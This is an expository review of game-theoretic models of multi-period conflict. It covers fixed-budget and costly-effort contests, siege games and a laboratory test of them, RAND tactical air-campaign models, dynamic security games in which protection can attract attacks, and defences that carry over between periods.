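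A fixed budget describes a short conflict better than a long one, because in a long conflict a side has time to replace what it uses. Klumpp and Konrad cite a comparison between Napoleon's campaign against Russia, which lasted less than six months, and Alexander the Great's campaign in Asia, which lasted more than ten years.

### Paying for the budget beforehand

Both assumptions can apply to the same conflict, as when a country pays for an army in peacetime and then cannot enlarge it during a war. Klumpp and Konrad model this by letting each side buy its budget before the series begins, at a cost of 1 per unit, with a prize of 1 for the winner. Each side sees what the other has bought, and then they fight under the ratio formula.

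Each side spends 1/4 of the prize's value on resources for a single battle, 3/8 for a best-of-three series and 15/32 for a best-of-five, so together they spend 50%, 75% and 94% of it. They spend more on a longer series because a small lead in resources is more likely to decide it. Their budgets are equal, so each side still wins half the time.

For a best-of-seven series, the same calculation gives 35/64 each. Each side can expect to win only half the prize, so it would do better to buy nothing. This can't be an equilibrium, and the sides have to randomise over how much to buy. In a very long series, the side with the larger budget almost always wins, and Klumpp and Konrad show that buying a random amount between 0 and 1 is then close to an equilibrium. On average, the two sides together spend nearly the whole value of the prize. The length of the series therefore changes how much they buy,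 but they still divide it evenly across the battles.

### Repeated attacks on one target

A defender who guards a single target usually has to win every battle, because the attacker needs to break through only once. A siege of four battles is like the rest of a best-of-seven series in which the attacker already leads 3–0, so Klumpp and Konrad's proof covers it. If both sides have fixed budgets, each spends a quarter of its budget on each battle.

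If the defender has a budget of 60 and the attacker has 40, the defender survives four battles with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13, and ten with probability 0.006. She is very unlikely to survive a long series, but she has no better use for her resources, so she still spreads them evenly across the battles.

Defences such as bunkers can survive a battle and be used again in the next. *Shield versus sword resource distribution in K-round duels* (Hausken and Levitin, 2010) models two sides that attack each other for up to K rounds. Each side divides its resources between protection, which lasts, and weapons, which it uses up in equal portions over the rounds. The duel ends early if a target is destroyed.

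How the two sides divide their resources between weapons and protection depends on what they want. If each side cares only about its own survival, both put everything into protection. If each cares only about destroying the other, both put everything into weapons. Hausken and Levitin also study a fight over a single target, where one side wants to destroy its opponent and the opponent wants to survive. If the two sides are otherwise equal, the one trying to destroy its opponent puts the larger share into weapons.

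A small calculation gives an idea of how the number of rounds matters when defences last. An attacker and a defender have equal resources. He divides his equally over K attacks on one target, while her protection stands at full strength in every round. For comparison, the last column assumes that she has to divide her resources over the rounds too. The chance that the target survives is:

| Attacks | Lasting protection, exponent 1 | Lasting protection, exponent 2 | Protection used up each round |
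|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

With an exponent of 1, the attacker gains a little by attacking more often, although the target's chance of survival never falls below 0.37. With an exponent of 2, small attacks against strong protection almost always fail, so the attacker does best to put everything into one attack. If protection doesn't last, the defender loses this advantage, and each extra round halves the target's chance of survival.

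### The siege game

*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) models a siege in which effort costs money. The attacker wins a prize if he wins one battle, and the defender wins a prize if she wins all of them. Each battle is an all-pay auction, in which the side that spends more wins and both sides pay what they spent. This allows an exact solution. Levitin and Hausken had modelled repeated attacks on one target with the ratio formula, but they had to rely mostly on numerical simulations.

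In a single battle, holding the target is worth $v_D$ to the defender and taking it is worth $v_A$ to the attacker, where $v_D$ is larger. Being predictable would hurt either side. If the attacker knew how much the defender was going to spend, he would either spend slightly more or stay away, and if he was going to stay away, she would be wasting her money.

The attacker never spends more than $v_A$, because that is all he can win. The defender can therefore guarantee a win by spending $v_A$, which leaves her with $v_D - v_A$. In equilibrium she expects to earn this amount, and he expects to earn nothing. She chooses her spending uniformly at random between 0 and $v_A$. He doesn't attack with probability $1 - v_A/v_D$, and otherwise chooses his spending the same way. He wins half the times he attacks, so she wins the battle with probability $1 - v_A/(2v_D)$.

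The rest follows by backward induction. With two battles left, surviving the current one doesn't earn the defender $v_D$. It earns her the right to fight the last battle, from which she expects $v_D - v_A$. The attacker still gets $v_A$ if he wins now, and expects nothing if he has to go on to the last battle. They are therefore in the same auction as before, except that her prize is smaller. If it is still larger than his, she expects to earn $v_D - 2v_A$. Each additional battle takes another $v_A$ off, so with r battles left the prize she is fighting for is

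$$v_D - (r-1)\,v_A,$$

as long as this is positive.

If the target is worth 4.5 to her and 1 to him, the formulas give:

| Battles left | Her prize for surviving this one | Chance she wins it | Chance she holds out to the end | Attacker's average spending now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
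| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

With five battles left, surviving the current one is worth 0.5 to her and winning it is worth 1 to him, so he is the stronger bidder and she spends nothing half the time. (Deck and Sheremeta's table prints the formula for her chance of winning in this case upside down, which would make her certain to win.) With six battles left, she would expect to earn nothing even if she survived the first, so she has no reason to spend anything on it, and the attacker wins with the smallest possible effort. In general, she gives up at once if the number of battles is at least $v_D/v_A + 1$.

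If the defender has the advantage from the start, she spends $v_A/2$ on average in every battle, however many there are. The attacker spends less as the siege goes on, because each battle the defender wins brings her closer to the full prize and makes her harder to beat. In a four-battle siege, his average spending falls from 0.33 in the first battle to 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 in the next three. Deck and Sheremeta find that in a siege with no last battle, the defender gives up immediately, since winning a battle would only leave her where she started.

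They ask why attackers don't lay siege to everything when long sieges favour them so much. Their model leaves out limits on resources, costs that don't help to win a battle, and other targets the attacker could choose. Real attackers may also value a target much less than its owner does, which lengthens the siege the owner is willing to endure.

### Why the defender gives up

In this siege, unlike the fixed-budget one, effort costs money and the side that spends more on a battle always wins it. To separate the effects of these two differences, one can solve the siege with costly effort and the ratio formula for each battle.

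In a ratio contest with prizes P for her and Q for him, she wins with probability p = P/(P+Q) and expects to earn Pp². With one battle left, her prize is 4.5 and his is 1, so she wins with probability 0.82 and expects to earn 3.01. With two left, her prize for surviving the first is that 3.01. His prize shrinks slightly to 0.97, because he expects to earn a little from the last battle if he fails in this one. Repeating the calculation gives the middle column of the table. The last column is for fixed budgets of 4.5 for her and 1 for him, chosen so that the two ratio contests start from the same odds.

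| Battles in the siege | Effort costs money, higher spender wins | Effort costs money, ratio formula | Fixed budgets, ratio formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

With fixed budgets, a longer siege lowers the defender's chance of holding out only because she has to win more battles. Her chance of winning each battle stays at 0.82. When effort costs money, she also becomes less likely to win the opening battles as the siege gets longer. Under the ratio formula, she wins the first of six battles with probability 0.04, because winning it would commit her to paying for five more.

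So her behaviour depends on the number of battles because effort has a cost. The rule that the higher spender always wins only determines how abruptly she gives up. Under that rule she stops fighting at exactly six battles, while under the ratio formula her effort declines gradually.

### The siege in the laboratory

Deck and Sheremeta tested the theory on 96 undergraduates at Chapman University. Each student played 20 sieges, ten as the attacker and ten as the defender, against a randomly drawn opponent each time. After every battle, the computer displayed what both sides had spent and who had won. The students played for francs, an experimental currency worth four US cents each. They started with $20 to cover any losses, and the experimenters paid out the results of four randomly chosen sieges.

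The attacker's prize was always 50 francs. Each student played only one of three versions, which differed in the number of battles or the defender's prize. The theory predicts that the defender fights in the first version and gives up immediately in the other two.

| Battles | Defender's prize | Predicted chance of holding out | Observed | Predicted first-battle spending by defender | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
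| 3 | 150 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 25 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 150 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 15.0 |

As the theory predicts, adding a fourth battle and cutting the defenders' prize each reduced their chance of holding out. Both differences were statistically significant. But in the battles where the defenders should have given up and spent nothing, they did so less than 5% of the time.

In the four-battle version, defenders lost an average of 17.4 francs per siege, although they could have avoided any loss by not fighting. Attackers earned an average of 3.2 francs instead of the predicted 50, because they had to fight for a target that they should have won for almost nothing. The students didn't spend less as they gained experience, and their total spending had no clear trend over the 20 sieges.

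Spending within a siege also differed from the theoretical prediction. In the first version, defenders should have spent an average of 25 francs on every battle, but they spent 26.8, 32.6 and 39.2. Attackers should have reduced their spending from 25 to 12.5 to 8.3, but they spent 18, 13 and 17. Deck and Sheremeta's statistical tests showed that both sides fought harder as the siege neared its end.

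Many attackers made one big attack and otherwise spent very little, a pattern the averages don't show. In nearly half of the sieges that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was at least ten times the size of the second largest. The largest defence was less than twice the second largest in more than 90% of these sieges.

Deck and Sheremeta consider several explanations. Students may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, which could explain why defenders were reluctant to give up but not why attackers concentrated their effort. They may have wanted to justify money they had already spent. Risk aversion would make the results harder to explain, since a cautious defender should give up sooner. Students may also have acted as if they had a fixed budget for the whole siege, perhaps because they didn't want to spend more than the prize was worth. Defenders with a fixed budget would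 be right to keep fighting, but splitting it evenly would not explain why they spent more in later battles. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that longer sieges are harder to survive, but not the prediction that people recognise a hopeless siege and stop.

### Falling behind

Costly effort also discourages a side that falls behind in an even contest. Suppose two sides play a best-of-three series with the ratio formula, where winning the series is worth 1 to each side and each unit of effort costs 1. If the score reaches 1–1, each side spends 0.25 on the deciding battle and expects a net gain of 0.25.

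Suppose one side has won the first battle. If it wins the second, it gets 1, and if it loses, it expects 0.25 from the decider, so the second battle is worth 0.75 to it. The other side gets nothing if it loses and only reaches the decider if it wins, so the battle is worth 0.25 to it. The leader spends 0.14 and the other side 0.05, and the leader wins with probability 0.75. With equal fixed budgets, both sides would spend a third of their budget on the second battle, and each would win it half the time. The winner of the first battle therefore wins the series with probability 0.875 if effort costs money, and 0.75 if budgets are fixed. Klumpp and Polborn (2006) studied such contests and called the leader's growing advantage momentum.

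To win a tug-of-war, a side has to get a set number of battle wins ahead of its opponent, so the contest can go back and forth for a long time. Klumpp reviews several models in which effort is costly. In the earliest, by Harris and Vickers (1987), the leader puts in more effort than the side that is behind, whose effort falls as the gap grows. Agastya and McAfee (2006) got different results by adding a penalty for losing and discounting later payoffs, which gives the side that is behind a reason to delay defeat. Their model has one kind of equilibrium in which effort rises as the gap widens, and another in which both sides eventually stop fighting without a winner.

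Klumpp's own model is a tug-of-war with fixed budgets. He finds an equilibrium in which, in each battle, both sides spend the same percentage of their remaining budgets, so neither side's chance of winning a battle changes with the score. If the budgets are equal, that percentage is one divided by the expected number of battles remaining. When winning requires a two-win lead, each side spends a quarter of its remaining budget if the score is level and a third if one side is ahead. The solution holds only if the exponent in the ratio formula is 1/2 or less, and Klumpp checked part of this numerically rather than proving it.

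Contests between teams offer another test of the explanation. In a model by Fu, Lu and Pan (2015), a different pair of team members fights each battle in a best-of-N series. Members bear the cost of their own effort, while everyone on the winning team shares the prize. Even so, the team that is behind isn't discouraged. If the members of each team are alike, a team's chance of winning a battle stays the same throughout the series. Each battle raises one team's chance of winning the series by as much as it lowers the other's, so both fighters have the same amount at stake, and neither bears the cost of later battles.

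## Forces and targets destroyed along the way

In an attrition game, the enemy can destroy forces a side was saving, whereas a side that fights from a budget loses only what it decides to use. An aircraft lost in one period can't fly in the next, and a destroyed bridge can't be bombed again. The state of the game is the set of forces and targets that have survived so far. Every action earns something now and changes what is left for the remaining periods. This effect on later periods usually matters more when more periods remain, though it doesn't always shift strategy in the same direction.

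### The RAND air campaigns

In the 1950s, analysts at RAND asked how an air force should divide its aircraft among missions over a campaign of several strikes. Bombing enemy aircraft on their airfields does not immediately help the troops on the ground, but it leaves the enemy with fewer aircraft for the rest of the campaign. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls that RAND first played such a war on an analogue computer. Its staff then ran a large sample of strategies on an IBM 701, picked out the good ones by inspection, and eventually solved a simplified version mathematically.

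Dresher (1954), in *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign*, modelled two missions, attacks on enemy aircraft and attacks on surface targets. Berkovitz and Dresher (1959) added a third, air defence, in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*. They gave the full mathematics in *A Multimove Infinite Game with Linear Payoff* (1960).

In this model, Blue has p aircraft and Red has q. On each strike, Blue sends x aircraft to attack Red's aircraft, keeps u for air defence, and sends the rest to support its troops. At the same moment, Red sends y to attack and keeps w for defence. Both sides know the size of both forces and everything that has happened so far. The forces available for the next strike are

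$$p' = \max\big(0,\; p-\max(0,\,y-u)\big), \qquad q' = \max\big(0,\; q-\max(0,\,x-w)\big).$$

Each defending aircraft cancels one attacker, and each remaining attacker destroys one enemy aircraft after that aircraft has flown its mission for the strike. Blue's payoff from the strike is the number of its ground-support aircraft minus the number of Red's. The payoffs add up over the campaign, and the game is zero-sum. Neither side receives replacements.

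### Why the campaign ends with ground support

On the last strike, both sides send everything to ground support, since destroying an enemy aircraft is worth nothing when no strike follows. They do the same on the second-to-last strike. An aircraft that attacks gives up one unit of ground support, and at best it destroys one enemy aircraft that would have delivered one unit on the last strike. It therefore only breaks even, and does worse if the enemy is defending. An aircraft on air defence also breaks even at best.

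With three strikes left, the same attacker can save its side two units by giving up one, and both sides stop flying ordinary ground-support campaigns. The defender likewise paid for the barrier once and benefited from it in every remaining period.

The length of the final phase therefore depends on how many aircraft an attacker destroys. If it destroys half an aircraft on average, attacking just breaks even with three strikes left, and the last three strikes go to ground support. If it destroys a quarter of an aircraft, the last five strikes go to ground support. In Dresher's 1954 solution, the best tactics also depend on the attrition rates.

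The final phase also exists only because the model gives aircraft no value after the campaign. If each survivor were worth two units of ground support afterwards, attacking would be worthwhile even on the last strike. This matters when analysts use such a model to compare air forces. *Revised OPTSA Model* (Anderson, Bracken and Schwartz, 1975) describes a later computer model, built at the Institute for Defense Analyses, with much the same three missions. Its users could score a war by firepower delivered, the position of the front line or surviving aircraft, and the same data could produce very different optimal strategies depending on the score.

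### The earlier strikes

Suppose Blue has 60 aircraft and Red has 40, with three strikes left. One optimal plan for Blue is to attack with 40, as many as Red has, and send the other 20 to ground support. If Red attacks with everything, Blue's lead in ground support on that strike is 20. Blue then has 20 aircraft left and Red has none, so the last two strikes add 40, for a total of 60. If Red defends with everything, neither side loses an aircraft, and Blue's lead is 20 on each of the three strikes, again for a total of 60. If Red sends everything to ground support, it loses all its aircraft, and Blue's total is 100.

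Blue can announce this plan without losing anything, because Red gains the same whether its aircraft attack or defend. Each Red aircraft that attacks destroys a Blue aircraft, each one that defends saves a Red aircraft, and either result is worth two units over the last two strikes.

Red, the weaker side, has to be unpredictable. If Blue knew that Red would attack with everything, Blue could attack with 40 aircraft and defend with 20, for a total of 80. If Blue knew that Red would defend with everything, Blue could send all 60 to ground support while Red delivered none, for a total of 100. Any fixed split of Red's 40 aircraft would still let Blue get at least 80 if Blue knew the split. Red therefore tosses a coin to decide whether to attack or defend with its whole force, which holds Blue to an average of 60.

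Berkovitz and Dresher prove that this pattern holds for campaigns of any length. Before the last two strikes, the stronger side has an optimal plan with no randomness in it, and the weaker side randomises among missions, sending its entire force on one of them. Their formulas give these plans for the current strike when Blue has 60 aircraft and Red has 40:

| Strikes left | Blue attacks with | Blue defends with | Blue's ground support | Red's plan | Blue's expected total lead |
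|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | ground support | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | ground support | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 20 | attack 0.50, defend 0.50 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 0 | attack 0.50, defend 0.50 | 90 |
| 5 | 48.2 | 11.8 | 0 | attack 0.53, defend 0.47 | 127 |
| 6 | 46.6 | 13.4 | 0 | attack 0.52, defend 0.48 | 167 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 15.6 | 0 | attack 0.57, defend 0.43 | 249 |

With four or more strikes left, both sides first fight for control of the air and give their troops no support, and that fight ends abruptly. In the five-strike campaign, if Red attacks on the first strike, it loses all 40 aircraft. Blue has 31.8 left and flies unopposed ground support on the other four strikes. If Red defends, it loses 8.2 aircraft, Blue loses none, and the fight continues with the remaining aircraft.

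Blue's average lead per strike rises from 20 in a short campaign to 31 in an eight-strike one, although the starting forces are the same. The longer campaign gives Blue more time to use its air superiority after winning it. Blue also moves some aircraft from attack to defence, because it can wear down a defending Red more slowly and keep more aircraft back in case Red attacks.

Red chooses its odds of attacking so that Blue neither gains nor loses, on average, by moving one aircraft from attack to defence. If Red attacks, that aircraft saves another Blue aircraft, which can fly on every later strike. If Red defends, Blue fails to destroy a Red aircraft it would otherwise have destroyed. With five strikes left and these forces, saving a Blue aircraft is worth 4 and destroying a Red aircraft is worth 4.5, so Red attacks with probability 4.5/8.5, or 0.53.

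A badly outnumbered side often flies ground support even when many strikes remain. With four strikes left and odds against it of more than 7 to 3, Red attacks, defends or flies ground support with a probability of one third each. With ten strikes left and odds worse than about 2.6 to 1, it flies ground support 61% of the time, defends 28% of the time and attacks 11% of the time. At these odds, Blue can attack and defend in force and still have aircraft left for ground support. Red will probably lose its force soon, so it often does best to use its aircraft for ground support while it has them. A very weak side in a long campaign thus behaves much like either side in the last two strikes, because in both cases there is little value in saving aircraft for later.

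When each side has only one kind of aircraft, the stronger side plays predictably and only the weaker side randomises. This changes in *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War*, where bombers can attack enemy aircraft or support troops, and fighters can defend or support troops. Both sides still use the last strikes entirely for ground support, but both have to randomise in the early ones.

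### Campaigns with no last strike

Fulkerson and Johnson (1957), in *A Tactical Air Game*, solved a related model for both finite and infinite campaigns, in the case where the two sides have the same attrition rates. An infinite campaign has no final phase for the players to reason back from. Adding a discount factor β to Berkovitz and Dresher's model shows what difference this makes. An enemy aircraft destroyed now would have delivered one unit of ground support on every later strike, and those units are worth

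$$\beta+\beta^2+\beta^3+\dots=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

today. This is more than the one unit that the attacker gives up if β is above 1/2. At or below 1/2, both sides can fly ground support from the first strike onwards, and neither gains by attacking. Above 1/2, that can't be an equilibrium, and it doesn't become one as the campaign goes on, because the future always looks equally long. In a finite campaign, the two sides may fight for the air early on and then both abandon the fight on a date that they know in advance.

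### Would commanders toss a coin?

Some modellers in the 1970s wanted to drop randomisation, arguing that commanders might abhor it and that a war happens only once. They proposed that each side choose the single plan with the best worst case. Anderson, Bracken and colleagues (1976), in *On MaxMin and MinMax Strategies in Multi-Stage Games and ATACM*, objected that a commander makes many allocation decisions in one war. Three raids a day into each of two areas for 30 days require 180 decisions, which give an enemy plenty of chances to notice a fixed plan.

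In their small example, Blue's best worst-case plan is to attack airbases every day, which guarantees it a payoff of 2. An enemy that expects this can switch to interception and push Blue's payoff down towards 2, whereas an optimal mix would give Blue an average of 3.4. Commanders try to avoid being predictable, and a mixed strategy is a reasonable way to represent that, even though they may not choose at random. The argument for mixing is weaker if the first raid can decide the war, as it can in Berkovitz and Dresher's model when Red attacks early. Anderson and colleagues concede that such a war looks more like a single play of the game.

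Dalkey considered the conclusions of such simplified games hypotheses that needed further testing, for example by detailed simulation. The end effect is probably the most fragile conclusion, because it depends on both sides knowing which strike is last.

### Targets the attacker wants to keep

In the air campaigns, a longer horizon gives each side more reason to destroy the enemy's aircraft, because any that survive would do damage later. A target that can't fight back may instead be a source of future income for the attacker, which he loses if he destroys it. Iqbal and colleagues study a game in which this can reverse the effect of protection.

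The defender has a number of assets and too few resources to protect them all. In each period she commits to a coverage for every asset, which is the probability that it is protected. The attacker sees these probabilities and strikes one asset. If it is unprotected, the strike destroys it and he gains R. If it is protected, it survives and he loses C. With coverage D, his expected payoff in a one-period game is

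$$(1-D)R - DC \;=\; R - D\,(R+C).$$

Each unit of coverage lowers the attacker's payoff by R + C, which Iqbal and colleagues call his coverage swing. This swing is positive in any ordinary security game because protection makes a target less attractive.

Now let there be more periods. Write V(S) for what the attacker expects from the remaining periods if the set of surviving assets is S, and V(S−n) for the same thing if asset n is gone. With discount factor δ, striking asset n pays

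$$(1-D_n)\big[R_n+\delta V(S-n)\big] + D_n\big[-C_n+\delta V(S)\big].$$

This has the same form as the one-period payoff, with $R_n+\delta V(S-n)$ in place of $R_n$ and $C_n-\delta V(S)$ in place of $C_n$. The defender's payoffs change in the same way, so each period keeps the form of a one-period security game. Adding the attacker's two adjusted numbers gives the new coverage swing:

$$R_n + C_n - \delta\big[V(S)-V(S-n)\big].$$

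The term in brackets is what the attacker loses in later periods by destroying asset n now. If the discounted loss exceeds $R_n+C_n$, the swing is negative. The attacker then prefers a failed strike, because the asset will still be there next period, so protecting the asset makes it more attractive to strike.

### Three assets and two periods

In the worked example, the defender has three assets and one unit of coverage to divide among them, there are two periods, and δ is 1. The payoffs from a strike are:

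| Asset | Attacker, if unprotected | Attacker, if protected | Defender, if unprotected | Defender, if protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | −7 | −6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | −7 | −1 | 6 |

Asset 1 offers a small gain at no risk, while assets 2 and 3 are worth more but carry a severe penalty for a failed attack. The attacker must attack an asset in every period.

If all three assets are still standing in the last period, the defender uses her whole unit of coverage to make them equally attractive to the attacker, so that 1 − D₁ = 4 − 11D₂ = 4 − 11D₃. She puts 5/13 on asset 1 and 4/13 on each of the others. Asset 1 gets the most because a unit of coverage there lowers the attacker's payoff by only 1, compared with 11 elsewhere. His expected payoff is 8/13, or 0.62. By the usual convention he breaks the tie in her favour and strikes asset 3, which gives her an expected payoff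 of 15/13, or 1.15. A myopic defender would use the same coverage in the first period.

To find the forward-looking defender's first-period coverage, the analyst also needs the last-period values for smaller sets of survivors. If the attacker has destroyed asset 2 or asset 3, he expects 0.33 in the last period. If he has destroyed asset 1, he has to strike one of two dangerous assets, each with coverage of one half, and he expects to lose 1.5. Adding these values to the first-period payoffs gives:

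| Asset struck in the first period | Attacker's two-period payoff, if unprotected | If protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 |
| 2 or 3 | 4 + 0.33 = 4.33 | −7 + 0.62 = −6.38 |

The attacker gains 1 now by destroying asset 1 but loses 2.12 later because it was his only safe target, so he would rather find it protected.

The defender wants the attacker to strike asset 3, where she loses little if he succeeds and gains most if he fails, and she wants the coverage there to be as high as possible. But if she raises it too far, he will strike asset 1 instead, which is worth −0.5 to him when it has no coverage. She can therefore raise the coverage of assets 2 and 3 until striking either one is also worth −0.5 to him, which happens at about 0.45 each. That uses 0.90 of her unit, and she leaves the rest unused.

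The defender wouldn't gain by using the leftover 0.10 on any asset. On asset 2 it would change nothing, because the attacker would still strike asset 3. On asset 3 it would lead him to strike one of the other two assets, which is worse for her. On asset 1 it would raise his payoff from striking that asset from −0.5 to −0.39, so he would switch to it, and her expected payoff over the two periods would fall from 3.41 to −2.55. The myopic coverage would give her 2.43.

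In a one-period game where both players have positive swings and all targets are equally attractive, the defender's best plan leaves coverage unused only if some target already has full protection. In this game, no asset is more than 45% covered. Protection normally makes an attack less likely to succeed and the target less tempting. In the first period, these two effects conflict for asset 1, and the defender deters the attack by leaving the asset open.

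### The jump at 26/55

How much the second period counts determines which of these solutions applies. The attacker's swing at asset 1 is 1 − (55/26)δ, which reaches zero at δ = 26/55, or about 0.47. Iqbal and colleagues solve the first period for every discount factor:

| Discount factor | Coverage of asset 1 | Coverage of assets 2 and 3, each | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1 |
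| just below 26/55 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 26/55 and just above | 0 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

As the weight on the future rises, the defender gradually moves coverage away from asset 1. When the weight reaches 26/55, she drops the remaining 0.29 all at once, although neither side's expected payoff jumps. At that point, coverage of asset 1 has no effect on the attacker's choice, and she does equally well with or without it. The tie-breaking rule is that she then uses as few resources as possible. Below the threshold, the coverage helps keep the attacker away from asset 1, but above it, the coverage draws him there.

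Two planners who estimated δ at 0.46 and 0.48 would therefore give quite different orders. Either would lose little by following the other's plan as long as the attacker still struck asset 3, but could lose a lot if the attacker broke near-ties against the defender.

### If the attacker can stay at home

The effect in this example depends entirely on the rule that the attacker must strike in every period. Iqbal and colleagues test what happens when he can decline and receive 0 for that period. He would then not attack in the last period, where he expects to lose 1.5, so destroying asset 1 lowers his later payoff by only 0.62, less than the 1 he gains from destroying it. The swing at asset 1 is positive again, at 5/13. (The paper prints 395/2912, but the coverage it reports fits 5/13.) The forward-looking defender covers the assets at 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 and uses her whole unit, almost as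 the myopic defender does.

They then searched several thousand random games with two periods, three assets and the option to decline, concentrating on payoffs that should favour a reversal, and found none. One reason applies when the defender wants only to minimise the attacker's payoff. In the last period she could leave asset n open and cover the others as if n were already gone. The attacker would then get the larger of the prize for destroying n and what he could have had without n. Since he never has to accept less than 0, n's survival is worth at most R to him. Protecting n lowers his payoff today by R + C, so the swing can't turn negative.

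The defenders in these games also gain more from some failed attacks than from others, so the argument doesn't settle the general case. It also covers only two periods. With more periods, the attacker could hope to exploit a surviving asset several times, but the number of possible sets of survivors doubles with each extra asset, so larger searches take a lot of computation. Iqbal and colleagues leave open whether a reversal can still occur when declining is an option.

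They regard a forced strike as natural in combat, where a commander has already committed the attacking force. Assuming that the attacker must strike is a much stronger assumption for poaching or illegal fishing, where attackers can easily and cheaply stay home. On present evidence, a defender in those settings has little reason to leave her most exposed asset open.

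## Defences that last and attackers who save up

In an attrition game, forces and targets only shrink, but in many conflicts each side can also build something up between periods. A defender can add cameras to last year's fence, and an attacker can save money or weapons for a bigger strike. Both choices give up something now for a later benefit, so their value depends on how many periods remain.

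### How long a defence keeps working

Carryover is the share of a defence that still works one period later. A night of patrols has a carryover of 0, while the barrier that the defender could buy for 10 had a carryover of 1. If a share ρ survives each period, a unit bought with r periods left gives 1 unit of protection now, ρ in the next period, ρ² in the one after, and so on, for a total of

$$1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{r-1}=\frac{1-\rho^r}{1-\rho}.$$

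| Periods left | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20 |

At ρ = 0.5, total protection levels off at 2 after a few periods, so a defender with twenty periods left has hardly more reason to buy than one with five. At ρ = 0.9, it keeps rising for many periods, towards 10. Discounting has the same effect as faster wear. With a discount factor of 0.9, a defence with ρ = 0.9 is worth no more than 5.3 units of protection today, however long the game lasts.

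Each extra unit of defence reduces the expected damage by less than the one before, which limits how much the defender buys. Suppose a target is worth 20 and the attacker strikes it with effort 1 in every period, whatever the defender does. If her standing defence is D, the expected damage is 20/(1+D) per period. She starts with no defence, each unit costs 1, and there is no discounting.

In a one-period game, she buys until the last unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens at D = 3.47. In a longer game, a unit bought today also saves her from buying ρ units tomorrow, so it really costs only 1 − ρ, as long as she would be buying again tomorrow anyway. She therefore wants a higher level of defence. Her purchase in the first period is:

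| Periods in the game | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.0 |

If half the defence wears out each period, the defender's first purchase is the same in every game of two or more periods. If a tenth wears out (ρ = 0.9), her first purchase grows with the length of the game up to eight periods, but no further. In a twenty-period game at this rate, she then replaces what wears out until the last six periods, when she buys nothing and lets the defence run down. Her first purchase keeps growing with the length of the game only if the defence never wears out.

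A myopic defender would hold her defence at 3.5 in every period. Over ten periods with ρ = 0.9, her damage and purchases would total 51, compared with 35 for a defender who looks ahead.

The attacker's effort is fixed in the previous example. If both sides' efforts carry over, the number of periods matters even less. Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize of 100 in every period under the ratio formula, and a fifth of each side's effort carries over to the next period. Without carryover, each would spend 25 per period. With it, each spends 31.25 in the first period, 18.75 in the last, and 25 in every period in between. A longer game only adds periods at 25.

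Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues (2004), in *Multi-period rent-seeking contests with carryover*, derived the same general result, that carryover moves effort to earlier periods without changing the total. When they ran the contest as an experiment, participants did move effort earlier, and they moved more when the carryover rate was higher.

### Several targets and a budget for each period

A defender with a fixed budget for each period can't buy ahead in this way, but she can change which targets she protects. *Modeling cumulative defensive resource allocation against a strategic attacker* studies a defender who divides a limited budget among several targets each period and an attacker who then chooses the probability of attacking each one. It finds that when more of the defence carries over between periods, the defender may, from the second period on, spend less on the targets she already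 protects and protect more targets.

For example, a defender has two targets, worth 20 and 10, and 1 unit to spend on protecting them each period. The attacker strikes with effort 1 wherever he expects to do the most damage. In the first period, the defender spends the whole unit on the more valuable target, which lowers the expected damage there to 10, the same as at the other target. If defences don't last from one period to the next, she does the same in every period.

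If half of the first unit survives, the defender needs only part of her new budget to keep the larger target equally unattractive. From the second period on, she spends 0.83 on the larger target and 0.17 on the smaller. At ρ = 0.9, the split is 0.70 and 0.30. The big change comes between the first and second periods, because the second is when she first has defences left over from the previous period.

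In this example, a far-sighted defender would make the same choices as a myopic one, because she can't move money between periods and the best split in one period never prevents the best split in the next. Foresight helps only if she can shift spending over time, or if an early choice limits a later one.

*Modeling cumulative defensive resource allocation* also estimates how much defence lowers an attack's chance of success. It combines attack records from the Global Terrorism Database with data on the grants that American cities received under the federal Urban Area Security Initiative from 2004 to 2012. The results were mixed, and the paper attributes this to the small number of attacks. So the contest success function, on which all these purchases depend, is still largely an assumption when the model is applied to terrorism.

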